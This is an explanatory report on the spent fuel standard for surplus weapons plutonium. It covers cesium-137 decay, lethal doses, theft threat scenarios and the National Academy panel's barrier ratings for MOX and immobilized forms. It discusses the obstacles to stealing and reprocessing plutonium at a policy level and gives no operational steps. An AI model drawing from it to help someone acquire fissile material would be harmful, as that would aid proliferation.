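# The Spent Fuel Standard and Radiation Barriers That Weaken over Time

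## Plutonium, spent fuel and the radiation around it

Spent nuclear fuel is fuel removed from a reactor once it can no longer sustain the chain reaction efficiently. It contains plutonium, which can be used as the explosive material of a nuclear weapon, and for years after removal it is so radioactive that anyone who handles it without shielding risks a fatal dose within minutes. The National Academy of Sciences' *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* (1994) proposed that plutonium from dismantled weapons should end up about as hard to reach as the plutonium in spent fuel, a criterion it called the spent fuel standard. Regulators also rely on this radiation, allowing lighter guarding for material that emits more than a set amount. But the radiation declines over time, and so does the protection it gives. Developers of AI models face a comparable problem, because the measures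 that stop people from getting harmful help from a model also weaken as attack methods improve and computing gets cheaper.

### How a reactor makes plutonium

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. These are isotopes, forms of one element whose nuclei hold different numbers of neutrons. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent uranium-235. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones, called fission products, releasing energy and a few more neutrons that go on to split other nuclei. Many fission products are intensely radioactive, and one, cesium-137, accounts for most of the penetrating radiation from spent fuel between roughly 5 and 100 years after it leaves the reactor.

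Some of the neutrons instead enter uranium-238 nuclei, which then quickly decay into plutonium-239. The reactor process that makes the plutonium also surrounds it with radioactive debris that makes it hard to handle. Some of the plutonium splits too, adding to the reactor's output. The rest makes up about 1 percent of the weight of spent fuel from American reactors, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Plutonium* (updated 2025).

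Fuel goes into the reactor as pellets inside metal tubes, called fuel rods, that are 3.5 to 4.5 meters long and are grouped in square bundles called fuel assemblies. Typical assemblies measure 15 to 23 centimeters on a side and weigh 275 to 685 kilograms, according to the National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006). Workers can lift an assembly out of a reactor, storage pool or shipping cask in one piece, but dividing it takes a good deal of cutting beside a strong source of radiation. The National Academy of Sciences' *Spent-Fuel Standard for Disposition of Excess Weapon Plutonium* (2000) therefore treated the whole assembly as the item a thief would have to remove.

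Spent fuel can't be used directly in a weapon because its plutonium is too dilute. A weapon maker must first separate the plutonium chemically from the uranium and fission products, a process called reprocessing. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, American scientists developed reprocessing for the nuclear weapons program of the Second World War, and some of the plutonium they recovered went into the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Civilian plants later adopted reprocessing to recover plutonium for reactor fuel, usually mixed-oxide fuel (MOX), a blend of plutonium oxide and uranium oxide.

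The chemistry of reprocessing is public knowledge. The work is hard largely because of the radiation, which forces operators to do the main steps with remotely controlled equipment for as long as the fuel stays intensely radioactive. The National Academy of Sciences judged in 1994 that this was by far the greatest difficulty for a country without its own reprocessing plants. It also judged that having to separate the plutonium was effectively no barrier for a country that already had such plants.

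Highly enriched uranium is simpler to protect than plutonium because its owner can blend it with uranium-238 until it cannot sustain a nuclear explosion. Reversing the blending requires enrichment technology that few have. No equivalent dilution is practical for plutonium, since it can be chemically separated from uranium or other elements mixed with it, and its own isotopes do not make it unusable in weapons. Protection for plutonium therefore has to come from its surroundings.

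### Weapons-grade and reactor-grade plutonium

The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs neutrons and turns into heavier isotopes, mainly plutonium-240. Weapon makers prefer nearly pure plutonium-239, so operators of military reactors remove the fuel early. The resulting plutonium, called weapons-grade, is about 93 percent plutonium-239. Early removal wastes fuel, so power companies leave theirs in much longer. This produces reactor-grade plutonium, which the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's trade body, defines as containing 19 percent or more plutonium-240.

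The 1994 committee and the trade body disagree about whether reactor-grade plutonium can make a bomb. The committee held that plutonium of virtually any isotopic composition is usable. It accepted that the heavier isotopes complicate a weapon and can reduce its force, but calculated that even in the worst case the explosion would be fearsome. The trade body calls reactor-grade plutonium entirely unsuitable because plutonium-240 emits neutrons spontaneously. The committee, whose members included a former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, addressed this neutron problem directly, while the trade body only mentions it. The committee's view is also the prudent one for anyone responsible for guarding the material.

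The National Academy of Sciences judged that the difference in risk between separated weapons-grade and separated reactor-grade plutonium is small compared with the difference between separated plutonium of any grade and plutonium still in spent fuel.

### Measuring radiation

Plutonium's own radiation does little to keep people away because it consists mostly of alpha particles, which cannot get through the skin and do their damage when someone inhales the material. An intact fuel assembly is dangerous because its fission products emit gamma rays, which can reach the internal organs from a distance.

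Two pairs of units describe how much radiation a body receives. The rad and the gray measure absorbed dose, the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue. One gray is one joule per kilogram, or 100 rad. The rem and the sievert measure dose equivalent, which accounts for some kinds of radiation doing more biological harm than others for the same energy. The dose in rem is the dose in rad multiplied by a quality factor, which the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Units of radiation dose* sets at 1 for gamma rays, 10 for neutrons of unknown energy and 20 for alpha particles. One sievert equals 100 rem. For gamma rays, which matter most with spent fuel, an absorbed dose of 100 rad (1 gray) is therefore a dose equivalent of 100 rem (1 sievert).

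Dose is the total radiation received, and dose rate is how fast that total builds up. A person who spends half an hour where the dose rate is 100 rem per hour receives 50 rem. The rate falls with distance from the source, so a dose rate means little without a stated distance. For a typical fuel assembly 15 years out of the reactor, the Academy committee gave dose rates of more than 2,000 rad per hour at one meter from its center and about 200 at five meters. At 2,000 rem per hour, a person standing at one meter would receive 450 rem, a dose that kills about half the people exposed to it, in under 14 minutes.

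People receive about 0.3 rem a year on average from natural sources, so 450 rem equals some 1,500 years of background radiation. A dose spread over that long would not cause the same kind of harm. Jerrold Bushberg notes in *Radiation Exposure and Contamination*, a Merck Manual entry reviewed in 2025, that a single rapid dose does more damage than the same dose given over weeks or months.

### What a large dose does to a person

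A large, rapid dose of radiation to the whole body causes acute radiation syndrome. The full syndrome generally appears above about 70 rad, with mild symptoms possible from 30, according to *Acute Radiation Syndrome*, a fact sheet for clinicians from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Between 70 and 1,000 rad, the main injury is to the bone marrow. Nausea and vomiting start between an hour and two days after exposure. The patient may then feel well for one to six weeks while the marrow fails to replace blood cells. When blood counts drop far enough, infection and bleeding set in, and most patients who die do so within a few months.

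The delay occurs because radiation does the most damage to the rapidly dividing stem cells that renew the blood, while mature cells already in circulation are more resistant and live out their normal lifespans. Illness begins when too few new cells replace them.

Estimates of the dose that kills half of those exposed differ somewhat. The NRC's glossary entry *Lethal dose (LD)* gives 400 to 450 rem, counting deaths within 30 days. The *Fact Sheet for Medical Providers* from REAC/TS, a US center that advises on radiation emergencies, gives 350 to 400 rad for healthy young adults who get no treatment, counting deaths within 60 days. The CDC gives a wider range of 250 to 500 rad, also counting deaths within 60 days. The figures vary with the period counted, the health of the people exposed and their medical care, since antibiotics and drugs that stimulate the marrow let people survive larger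 doses. A range of about 350 to 500 rem covers most of the estimates.

A dose in that range will probably kill a thief, but not soon enough to stop the theft. Death within three days generally requires more than 5,000 rad. When the Academy's 2000 panel rated the obstacles that spent fuel and similar materials present, it rated the radiation hazard to thieves "moderate" rather than high. It reasoned that even the strongest radiation from such materials would not incapacitate thieves at once if they took modest precautions, and that some thieves, or the people who sent them, might not know about the danger or might accept it. Against such thieves, the radiation makes theft harder but does not prevent it, partly because they need heavy equipment that guards are likely to notice.

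### Half-life

The half-life of a radioactive substance is the time in which half of its atoms decay. A quarter of the original amount is left after two half-lives, and an eighth after three. In general, the fraction left after a time t is (1/2)^(t/T), where T is the half-life.

Cesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years. If the cesium in an object produces a dose rate of 80 rem per hour today, it will produce 40 in 30 years, 20 in 60 years and 10 in 90 years. The radiation that discourages theft therefore fades within a few generations, but the plutonium-239 that a thief would want has a half-life of 24,100 years and loses only about a quarter of one percent of its atoms in 90 years.

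### Where the surplus plutonium came from

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. The two Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties and unilateral pledges by Presidents Bush, Gorbachev and Yeltsin committed both sides to retiring many thousands of them. Taking a weapon apart does not destroy its plutonium. By 1994 American workers were dismantling somewhat fewer than 2,000 weapons a year and storing the intact plutonium cores at the Pantex plant in Texas. The Academy committee expected 50 tonnes or more of plutonium to become surplus on each side. At its planning figure of 4 kilograms per weapon, 50 tonnes is enough for 12,500 weapons.

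General Brent Scowcroft, President Bush's national security adviser, had asked for the study in 1992. The committee concluded that the surplus was "a clear and present danger". Thieves might steal it in Russia, where the system of control was under severe strain, or either government might put it back into weapons. Even if neither government did, the National Academy of Sciences added in its 2000 study, other countries might see a stock of ready-to-use plutonium as a sign that the reductions were reversible, which would damage the prospects for further arms control.

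Governments would have to pay to dispose of the plutonium for the sake of security, because the market was not going to absorb it. Plutonium is more toxic to work with than uranium and needs much stricter security, so fuel made from it costs more than ordinary uranium fuel even when the plutonium itself is free. The committee estimated that using up 50 tonnes would add about $500 million in fuel costs, give or take $350 million, before any spending on reactors or licenses. By contrast, the United States had agreed to buy 500 tonnes of Russian highly enriched uranium, diluted to reactor fuel, for $11.9 billion over 20 years. In 2000 the two countries signed an agreement under which each would dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium.

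### A benchmark and a threshold

Disposing of plutonium requires deciding when it is safe enough. The world already held several times as much civilian plutonium as military plutonium, most of it in spent fuel, and by the committee's count the civilian stock was growing by 60 to 70 tonnes a year. The spent fuel standard uses that stock as its benchmark. Applying the standard means judging how a proposed form of the surplus plutonium compares with spent fuel in everything that makes spent fuel difficult, including its bulk and chemistry as well as its radiation.

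The other idea is a threshold. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear materials, have treated material as self-protecting, and so as needing less security, when its unshielded dose rate exceeds a fixed level. For many years that level was 100 rem per hour at one meter. An inspector can check the dose rate with an instrument. But the threshold covers only radiation, so a light, easily carried object could exceed it and still fall well short of the spent fuel standard.

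Plutonium that meets the spent fuel standard still needs guards. The Academy's 2000 panel wrote that the barriers in typical spent fuel are too low for it to count as adequately "self protecting", and wanted vaults, alarms and guards around it as well. Regulators set a fixed radiation threshold for self-protection, and every radioactive material eventually drops below it. The spent fuel standard instead compares plutonium with the world's spent fuel, whose radiation weakens with age, so a form of plutonium can keep meeting the standard while both become easier to steal.

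## What the spent fuel standard requires

In 1994, a National Academy of Sciences committee defined the spent fuel standard as making surplus weapons plutonium about as hard to get at and turn into weapons as the plutonium in civilian spent fuel, of which there was far more and the amount was still rising. The committee used the standard as a rough screen, setting aside any disposal method that could not meet it within a few decades at low to moderate risk. Until the plutonium met the standard, the committee wanted governments to apply the stored weapons standard, which means guarding and accounting for the material as strictly as intact nuclear weapons, so far as practicable.

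The US Department of Energy adopted the spent fuel standard on the committee's recommendation. The United States and Russia later settled on it for their surplus plutonium, with the approval of the other major industrial countries, according to *Confronting the Paradox in Plutonium Policies* in Issues in Science and Technology. Gray, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, described the department's goal in *An Analysis of Plutonium Immobilization Versus the "Spent Fuel Standard"* as making surplus plutonium as "inaccessible and unattractive" for weapons as the plutonium in spent fuel. Attractiveness matters because someone who wants plutonium will compare the available sources, and the Academy wanted the surplus to be no more tempting than the rest.

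### Which properties count

Spent fuel is hard to exploit for several reasons, and the 1994 wording did not settle how many of them a new form of plutonium had to reproduce. The National Academy of Sciences' panel on reactor options addressed this in a companion volume published in 1995. In *Criteria for Comparing Disposition Options*, the panel wrote that the standard implies no specific combination of radiation, isotopic mixture and dilution. The plutonium has to end up roughly as difficult "to acquire, process, and use in nuclear weapons" as the plutonium in commercial spent fuel. A form can therefore fall short in one respect and make up for it in another. The panel accepted spent MOX fuel with about twice the usual concentration of plutonium, as well as glass logs whose plutonium was still weapons-grade.

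Trade-offs like these require judgment. The National Academy of Sciences' 2000 panel considered a formula for deciding whether a form passes, but rejected the idea in *Clarifying the Spent-Fuel Standard*, a chapter of its study. Too many characteristics matter, their importance depends on the threat, and the world's spent fuel varies widely in type, irradiation and age. Closing a small gap in one characteristic can also cause delays that do more harm than the gap.

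The 1995 panel had already separated intrinsic barriers, which belong to the material, from barriers that depend on how people store it, such as a remote site, a vault or an armed guard force. It scored each barrier from 0 (negligible) to 4 (very large). For isotopic composition, highly enriched uranium scores 0, weapons-grade plutonium 1 and typical reactor-grade plutonium 2. For mass, anything a thief could hide on his person scores 0, while an object that needs a forklift, such as a large fuel assembly, scores 3.

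Spent fuel gets a 4 for both radiation and chemistry. Unirradiated MOX, which contains no fission products, gets a 2 for chemistry. The panel attributed the difference in chemistry scores mainly to the remote handling that spent fuel's radiation requires. By that reasoning, spent fuel loses part of its chemical barrier along with its radiation barrier as its fission products decay.

### Why guards and vaults do not count

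Only intrinsic barriers count toward the standard. A National Academy of Sciences panel defined these in 2000 as the properties of the smallest item that thieves could realistically remove from a store or a vehicle without first breaking it up. For spent fuel, that item is the fuel assembly. The panel left out the shipping cask because an ordinary cask would not delay determined thieves for long. If engineers had modified a cask to make its contents much harder to extract, the panel would assess the whole object case by case.

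The panel concluded that no amount of guarding could bring a substandard form of plutonium up to the standard. If vaults, alarms and guards counted, it argued, pure plutonium ingots or even intact weapon cores would meet the standard whenever the vault was strong enough. The United States would never accept Russian ingots in permanent storage as an adequate answer to the risk of theft or rearmament, and other countries would not take such storage, in Russia or the United States, as a sign of good intentions.

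### Fuel 20 to 30 years old

According to the 1994 committee's figures, the dose rate from an assembly 15 years out of the reactor is about a tenth of what it was after one year. A comparison with "spent fuel" therefore means little unless it gives the fuel's age.

The 1995 panel chose fuel 20 to 30 years old as its benchmark. It expected the two governments to process most of the surplus between roughly 2000 and 2030. During that period, upwards of 1,000 tonnes of civilian plutonium would probably be in spent fuel, some of it fresh from the reactor and some several decades old. The panel reasoned that if the surplus plutonium were as inaccessible as the plutonium in fuel from the middle of that age range, it would not noticeably increase the risks the civilian stock already posed.

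The National Academy of Sciences' 2000 panel applied the same idea in *Evaluating Pu Disposition Forms Against the Standard*. To judge a form made in 2010 at its condition in 2020, the panel compared it with fuel discharged in 1990, which would by then be about the middle of the age distribution of American spent fuel. It estimated that a typical 30-year-old assembly gives off 500 to 800 rem per hour at one meter, depending on reactor type. That is still several times the level at which regulators have counted material as self-protecting.

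The benchmark is spent fuel of middling age, which could mean either the middle of the existing stock or fuel aged 20 to 30 years. Under the first reading, the benchmark weakens as the stock's average age rises, which will happen where reactors close and stop adding spent fuel. Under the second, the benchmark stays fixed, but a growing share of the world's spent fuel falls below it. The Academy's reasoning fits the first reading better, because the Academy was always concerned with how the surplus compared with the plutonium in existing spent fuel.

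### A floor and a ceiling

The case for parity rests on which stock a thief, or a government seeking weapons, would choose. Suppose the two countries dispose of 100 tonnes of surplus plutonium, while civilian spent fuel holds 1,000 tonnes. If the surplus is easier to exploit, it becomes the preferred target, and the National Academy of Sciences warned in 1994 that it would then pose a unique problem indefinitely. If the surplus is about as hard to exploit, it adds a tenth to the material at risk without making any of it easier to exploit. If the surplus is far harder to exploit, the thief turns to the civilian fuel, so the extra protection does little to reduce the overall risk.

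The 2000 panel therefore called the standard both a floor and a ceiling on what is worth achieving through the material's properties. Going beyond the standard takes more money and time, and the plutonium stays in a form that is easier to use until the work is finished. The 1994 committee found, for example, that advanced reactors could consume 50 to 80 percent of the plutonium without reprocessing, but this would not greatly change the security risk from what was left. It estimated that sending 50 tonnes into space would cost more than $10 billion, excluding development and licensing. It put the extra cost of burning the same amount in ordinary reactors at between a few hundred million and a few billion dollars.

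The spent fuel standard sets an upper limit on how hard excess weapons plutonium needs to be to recover, but the Academy said each time that going further would be worthwhile if society were prepared to treat the civilian plutonium stock the same way.

Meeting the spent fuel standard is necessary but not sufficient. The National Academy of Sciences gave two reasons in 2000 why it is necessary. First, guards and vaults may be less reliable than the properties of the material, and their reliability is harder to demonstrate. The panel thought they were certainly less reliable in Russia than in the United States. Second, they do almost nothing to stop the government that owns them from taking the plutonium back, so other countries learn more about a government's intentions when it changes the material itself. Meeting the standard is not sufficient because spent fuel needs guards, and so does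 any plutonium form that only matches it.

A satisfactory final form does not make the whole disposal program safe. Material could be stolen at any step of conversion or transport, and the steps that make the final form more resistant usually add to the handling. The panel wanted decision makers to ask whether a more resistant final form was worth the risk of theft during conversion and transport. It noted that not everyone had accepted its account of the standard, and cited comments from a Livermore team that included Gray.

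### Three threats

How much each barrier is worth depends on who is trying to get past it. The 2000 panel considered three cases.

In what it called host-nation breakout, the country that holds the plutonium takes it back for its own arsenal. That country would want several hundred to several thousand kilograms, and it would have free access to the material and the industry to process it. It might not care about being detected.

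In theft for another state, the thieves are agents of a government seeking nuclear weapons, perhaps with help from inside the facility. They would want tens of kilograms, or at most one or two hundred. They would have little time and limited equipment at the site, but their government would probably have moderately good technical resources.

A non-state group might be satisfied with enough plutonium for one bomb. It would have the same trouble at the site, fewer resources afterward and a strong need for secrecy, but it would not need a weapon that performed well.

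The panel gave the three cases equal weight, reasoning that the most worrying one would change with time and circumstances. It then rated the importance of each intrinsic barrier as zero, low, moderate or high. Ranges in the table's first column depend mainly on whether the country is acting in secret. Ranges in the second column depend mostly on whether the thieves or the receiving state would process the material.

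| Barrier | Owner takes it back | Theft for another state | Theft for a non-state group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taking the material** | | | |
| Mass and bulk of the item | Zero to low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Low concentration of plutonium | Zero to low | High | High |
| Radiation hazard to those taking it | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Difficulty of partly separating the plutonium on site | Zero to low | High | High |
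| Heat, radiation and chemical traces that aid detection | Zero to moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| **Separating the plutonium** | | | |
| Difficulty of taking the item apart | Low | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| Difficulty of dissolving it and separating the plutonium | Low | Moderate to high | High |
| Quantity of material to process | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | High |
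| Hazards to those doing the work | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Traces that aid detection | Zero to moderate | Moderate to high | High |
| **Using the plutonium** | | | |
| Isotopic composition other than weapons-grade | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

No barrier rates high against the country that owns the plutonium. A nuclear power has the cranes, shielding and reprocessing experience to handle any form the panel could imagine. Isotopic composition is a greater obstacle than most of the other barriers, because plutonium that differs from weapons-grade would probably require changes to existing designs and new nuclear tests. Against the owner, the standard mostly delays reuse, gives other countries some chance to notice it and serves as a public sign of commitment. Nearly all of its practical value lies in preventing theft.

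### Why radiation rates only "moderate"

Although the radiation around spent fuel receives much attention, the National Academy of Sciences rated its hazard to thieves only "moderate", below both dilution and the difficulty of separating the plutonium on site. The Academy reasoned that the dose acts too slowly to stop a theft and that some thieves would not know of the danger or would accept it.

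Dilution rates higher because it determines the size of the operation. By the 2000 panel's figures, a large assembly weighs about 670 kilograms and contains some 6 kilograms of plutonium. A state that wanted 100 kilograms of plutonium would need about 17 assemblies, weighing more than 11 tonnes in total. Each additional assembly requires more people and equipment and gives guards more time to respond.

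Separation on site rates high for a related reason. Thieves who could leave the bulk and the radioactivity behind would find it much easier to transport and hide what they took. Ordinary spent fuel does not allow this, because its plutonium is spread throughout a ceramic that also contains the fission products.

In its final ranking for the theft stage, the panel gave the most weight to dilution, the difficulty of on-site separation, and the heat and radiation that help guards detect the material. For the processing stage, it stressed the quantity of material, the difficulty of the chemistry, and the signs that aid detection. It ranked mass and bulk, radiation hazards, and isotopic composition one step lower but still significant.

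This ranking affects how much of the standard survives the decay of the fission products. Plutonium in old spent fuel stays at about 1 percent and mixed through the ceramic, so dilution and the obstacle to on-site separation persist for thousands of years. The signals that help guards detect the fuel weaken, since fission products supply much of the heat and nearly all of the penetrating radiation, and the chemical processing becomes easier. The 1995 panel called fission-product radioactivity the principal barrier to processing spent fuel for weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the 2000 panel's "moderate" rating for hazards during processing. The two judgments can be reconciled if much of the radiation's effect falls under the row for dissolving and separating, which the later panel rated high against non-state groups. In that case, radiation and its loss both matter more than the rating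 in radiation's own row suggests.

### When the benchmark weakens

The standard requires only parity with spent fuel, so a form of surplus plutonium can meet it and still be badly protected if spent fuel itself is badly guarded. The 1994 committee saw this problem and wrote that its standard should not count as an "endorsement of today's standards of management for plutonium in spent fuel".

The danger also grows as the fuel ages. Edwin Lyman of the Nuclear Control Institute and Harold Feiveson of Princeton reported in *The Proliferation Risks of Plutonium Mines* (1998) that the International Atomic Energy Agency assumes a state would need one to three months to turn plutonium in irradiated fuel into weapon components, and one to three weeks for plutonium in unirradiated mixtures. Lyman and Feiveson put aged spent fuel in the one-to-three-week category.

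The 2000 panel did not expect anyone to go after disposed plutonium until easier sources had shrunk considerably, which would take decades. The governments that owned the plutonium still had large reserves of weapons and material, and thieves could hope to find separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Spent fuel and the forms modeled on it would therefore become worth stealing at about the time their radiation was fading.

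In 2000, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that external protection must increase as the material's radiation weakens. It said society should plan to strengthen the engineered and institutional barriers around spent fuel and comparable forms, and eventually bury the material in a monitored repository. The panel expected this to be necessary because the radiation would become less of a deterrent and the technology for handling and reprocessing spent fuel would become more common.

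This answer is in some tension with the panel's case for intrinsic barriers, which rested partly on doubts about whether guards and vaults would last. If those doubts are sound, they are stronger for guards and vaults that must last for centuries. The answer is more convincing for burial, which depends less on continuous human attention, and for dilution and bulk, which remain after the radiation has gone. It is weakest for fuel left indefinitely in surface storage.

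The Academy also did not say how much additional protection would be enough. The 1995 panel considered how well society needs to protect aging spent fuel to be one of several crucial questions outside its mandate. It thought no one could answer them without first knowing what role nuclear power would play in the future.

### Going beyond the standard

In the long term, the 1994 committee wanted to go beyond the spent fuel standard for both civilian and military plutonium. It thought governments could either put the material where people could hardly reach it or eliminate it, by splitting nearly all the plutonium atoms or removing them from human access altogether. It suggested that a plausible definition of elimination would be leaving only a few grams in a large truckload of waste.

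The committee estimated that using reactors to eliminate the world's whole stock of plutonium would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and take many decades or centuries. It held that this expense would not be justified if the best alternative already reduced the risk to an acceptable level, or if elimination created larger risks of its own. Reactors that run on fuel containing uranium-238 would also keep making plutonium in the meantime. The committee recommended a limited research program rather than a decision to proceed.

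Some nuclear scientists thought this too cautious. An American Nuclear Society panel chaired by Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium, argued that only consuming plutonium as fuel could wholly eliminate the risk in the long run. Lyman and Feiveson calculated what this would require in the United States, which then had about 35,000 tonnes of spent fuel and was adding about 2,000 tonnes a year. The country would need four reprocessing plants, each the size of Britain's large THORP plant, and nearly 40 fast reactors, which can split the heavier elements that ordinary reactors leave behind. The job would take hundreds to thousands of years, depending on how complete the destruction had to be. Throughout that time, large quantities of separated plutonium would pass through plants that are harder for inspectors to monitor than a sealed repository. Their objection is persuasive because it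 compares the risk created by the elimination program with the risk the program is supposed to remove.

Lyman and Feiveson also proposed a different benchmark for repositories, the material production standard. Under it, recovering plutonium from buried waste should be essentially as hard as obtaining weapon material from the least accessible alternative source, such as new production. They cited an estimate that a new program producing 100 kilograms of plutonium a year would cost $350 million to $800 million before reprocessing and take at least five years to build. This benchmark is usually stricter than parity with spent fuel, since a country with working reactors has easier sources. It does not weaken as cesium-137 decays, but it does as technology improves, and Lyman and Feiveson expected the cost of producing highly enriched uranium to fall significantly.

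## Testing a plutonium form against the standard

In fall 1998 the US Department of Energy asked the National Academy of Sciences whether the plutonium forms it planned to make would meet the spent fuel standard. The department was pursuing two methods. One was to burn the surplus plutonium in commercial reactors as MOX fuel, which would meet the standard once irradiated (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2015). The other, called immobilization, was to lock the plutonium in a durable solid with highly radioactive waste. The American-Russian agreement of 2000 assigned 25.5 tonnes of American plutonium to MOX and 8.5 tonnes to immobilization, according to *Background*, a chapter of the National Academy of Sciences' 2000 study.

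The panel judged only the finished forms. Its instructions, reprinted in the National Academy of Sciences' *Charge to the Panel*, excluded the risk of theft during manufacture and any forms outside the two routes. The panel gave the department an interim report in July 1999. Engineers changed the immobilization design before the panel finished, so its final judgment applies to the newer version.

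### Choosing the item

The panel's reference item was a fuel assembly from a light-water reactor, the common type cooled by ordinary water. Depending on the reactor, an assembly weighs about 250 or 670 kilograms and contains about 2.5 or 6 kilograms of plutonium. MOX fuel for the same reactors comes in identical assemblies.

CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, use much smaller assemblies, about half a meter long and 24 kilograms, which one person can lift. In 1995 the utility Ontario Hydro proposed a variant called CANFLEX, in which workers would load 40 slightly modified assemblies into tubes in a welded rack. The rack would weigh about a tonne, and the fuel would stay in the reactor long enough to release about two and a half times as much energy per tonne. No one had developed the idea further by 2000, but the panel included it to see how far engineers could improve on the standard CANDU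 assembly. For immobilization, the item was a steel canister 3 meters long that weighed about 2,500 kilograms when full.

When a rack or canister is treated as a single item, all its weight and radiation count as barriers to theft. That is fair only if thieves cannot quickly break it up, so the panel rated resistance to being broken up as a separate barrier.

The result of the test depends as much on the spent fuel chosen for comparison as on the plutonium form itself. *Plutonium disposition in CANDU reactors*, a 1995 conference paper on a study by Ontario Hydro and the American subsidiary of the reactors' designer, concluded that spent CANDU MOX would closely resemble the spent fuel CANDU reactors already produced, and that its plutonium would therefore be as unattractive as the plutonium in existing commercial spent fuel. The National Academy of Sciences compared the same assemblies with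 light-water fuel and found them far easier to steal. Both findings can be true, since ordinary CANDU fuel is also easier to carry off than light-water fuel. The Academy's stricter comparison is safer because putting surplus plutonium in 24-kilogram assemblies would add to the easiest targets in the civilian stock.

### Rating the barriers

The panel rated each form on the eleven barriers it had already weighted by importance. On each barrier, it could rate a form better than spent fuel, comparable, worse or much worse, where "worse" meant a lower barrier. It rated no form "much better" on any barrier.

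The panel compared 10-year-old forms with 30-year-old fuel, which favors the new forms because cesium-137 loses about 37 percent of its radioactivity in 20 years. The Academy's 1995 panel had compared an earlier design of glass log with a fuel assembly of the same age and found the log's radiation about a third as strong. In 2000 the panel found the canister comparable. A rating of "comparable" therefore applies to a particular decade and is a poor guide to how radioactive a form was when new.

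| | Spent light-water MOX | Standard CANDU MOX | CANFLEX rack | Can-in-canister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Assembly, 250 to 670 kg | Assembly, 24 kg | Rack of 40 assemblies, about 1,000 kg | Canister, about 2,500 kg |
| Plutonium by weight | 2 to 3 percent | 1.4 percent | 1.8 percent | About 1 percent |
| Dose rate at 10 years, rem per hour at one meter | 1,000 to 1,500 | About 50 | About 700 | About 500, given enough cesium |
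| Lower barriers than spent fuel | Dilution; quantity to process | Mass (much worse); radiation; detection of theft; hazards of processing | Separation on site; quantity to process | Isotopic composition (much worse); quantity to process |
| Higher barriers than spent fuel | Detection of theft; hazards of processing | None | Isotopic composition | Mass; difficulty of taking apart |
| Unsettled | None | None | None | Separation on site; detection of processing |
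| Verdict | Compliant | Noncompliant | Marginal | Contingent on tests and design changes |

Spent light-water MOX has two to four times the plutonium concentration of ordinary spent fuel, so thieves would need to steal and process less of it. But it also gives off more heat and radiation, which helps guards detect a theft, and its higher plutonium concentration raises the risk of an accidental chain reaction for anyone processing it. The panel found that the two barriers on which the MOX did worse were only slightly more important than the two on which it did better. It put the difference at about half the distance between "low" and "moderate" on its scale of importance, and judged that the fuel met the standard.

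Standard CANDU MOX was not better than spent fuel on any measure. A person standing a meter from one assembly would receive 450 rem, the dose that kills about half of those exposed, in about nine hours. The intact assembly's dose rate is 10 to 15 times lower than that of the reference assembly, mostly because the CANDU assembly is so small. Once the fuel was dissolved, its fission products would give off about half as much radiation as those of the reference fuel. Thieves would need nearly 100 assemblies to obtain 28 kilograms of plutonium. Together these would weigh about as much as one immobilization canister, but the thieves could carry them out by hand.

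The CANFLEX rack fixes most of this. It raises the dose rate to about 700 rem per hour and makes the item too heavy to move without equipment. However, the panel thought thieves might find the rack easier to break up than a light-water assembly, and it judged the result a close call.

The panel may have judged CANFLEX too generously. It rated CANFLEX worse than spent fuel on the quantity of material to process but comparable on the quantity to steal, although both ratings depend on the same concentration of plutonium. CANFLEX contains 1.8 percent plutonium, against about 1 percent in the reference fuel, so "worse" seems the more natural rating for both. The panel considered the quantity thieves must steal one of the most important barriers, so rating it "worse" would have put CANFLEX closer to failing.

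### Why the panel did not use a formula

The Department of Energy had asked the National Academy of Sciences to review earlier efforts to quantify the standard and suggest suitable metrics. The Academy's panel supplied ratings, but with less precision than the department had requested. It described its final step as "summing," in a manner of speaking, and relied on the considered judgment of experienced people.

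Suppose a formula converts the ratings into a score for each plutonium form. It counts a barrier's importance as 0 for zero, 1 for low, 2 for moderate and 3 for high, taking ranges at their midpoint and averaging over the three threats. A rating of "better" adds the barrier's importance to the form's score, "worse" subtracts it, and "much worse" subtracts it twice. Spent light-water MOX then scores −0.8, CANFLEX −2.8 and standard CANDU MOX −8.3, which is the same order as the panel's verdicts.

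If can-in-canister turned out comparable to spent fuel on both unsettled barriers, it would score −2.7, almost the same as CANFLEX. The panel called CANFLEX marginal but said it could judge can-in-canister compliant if those two barriers proved comparable. If "much worse" subtracts a barrier's importance three times instead of twice, the canister's score drops to −4.3 and CANFLEX's stays the same. The definition of the standard doesn't determine which multiplier is right or where the pass mark should be. If the panel had used a formula, its judgment would have gone into those two choices, where readers would find it harder to see.

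Numerical weights can be useful for choosing between two candidate forms, a decision that needs no pass mark. Cochran, Dunlop and colleagues (1997), in *Fissile Material Disposition Program Final Immobilization Form Assessment and Recommendation*, compared glass and ceramic as materials to hold the plutonium in the immobilization program. The Department of Energy gave them weights for six criteria, including 0.22 for resistance to theft, 0.19 for resistance to reuse by the owner and 0.11 for cost. The team recommended ceramic, partly because plutonium is harder to recover from it. They converted their qualitative ratings to numbers to see how sensitive the result was to the weights, and acknowledged that many of the ratings took considerable judgment.

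### Plutonium inside radioactive glass

The panel could not reach a verdict on one form, can-in-canister. Workers would press plutonium into ceramic disks, seal the disks in 28 steel cans, and mount the cans on a frame inside an empty canister. They would then fill the canister with molten glass containing radioactive waste. Each canister would hold about 29 kilograms of plutonium, and disposing of 50 tonnes would take 1,701 canisters.

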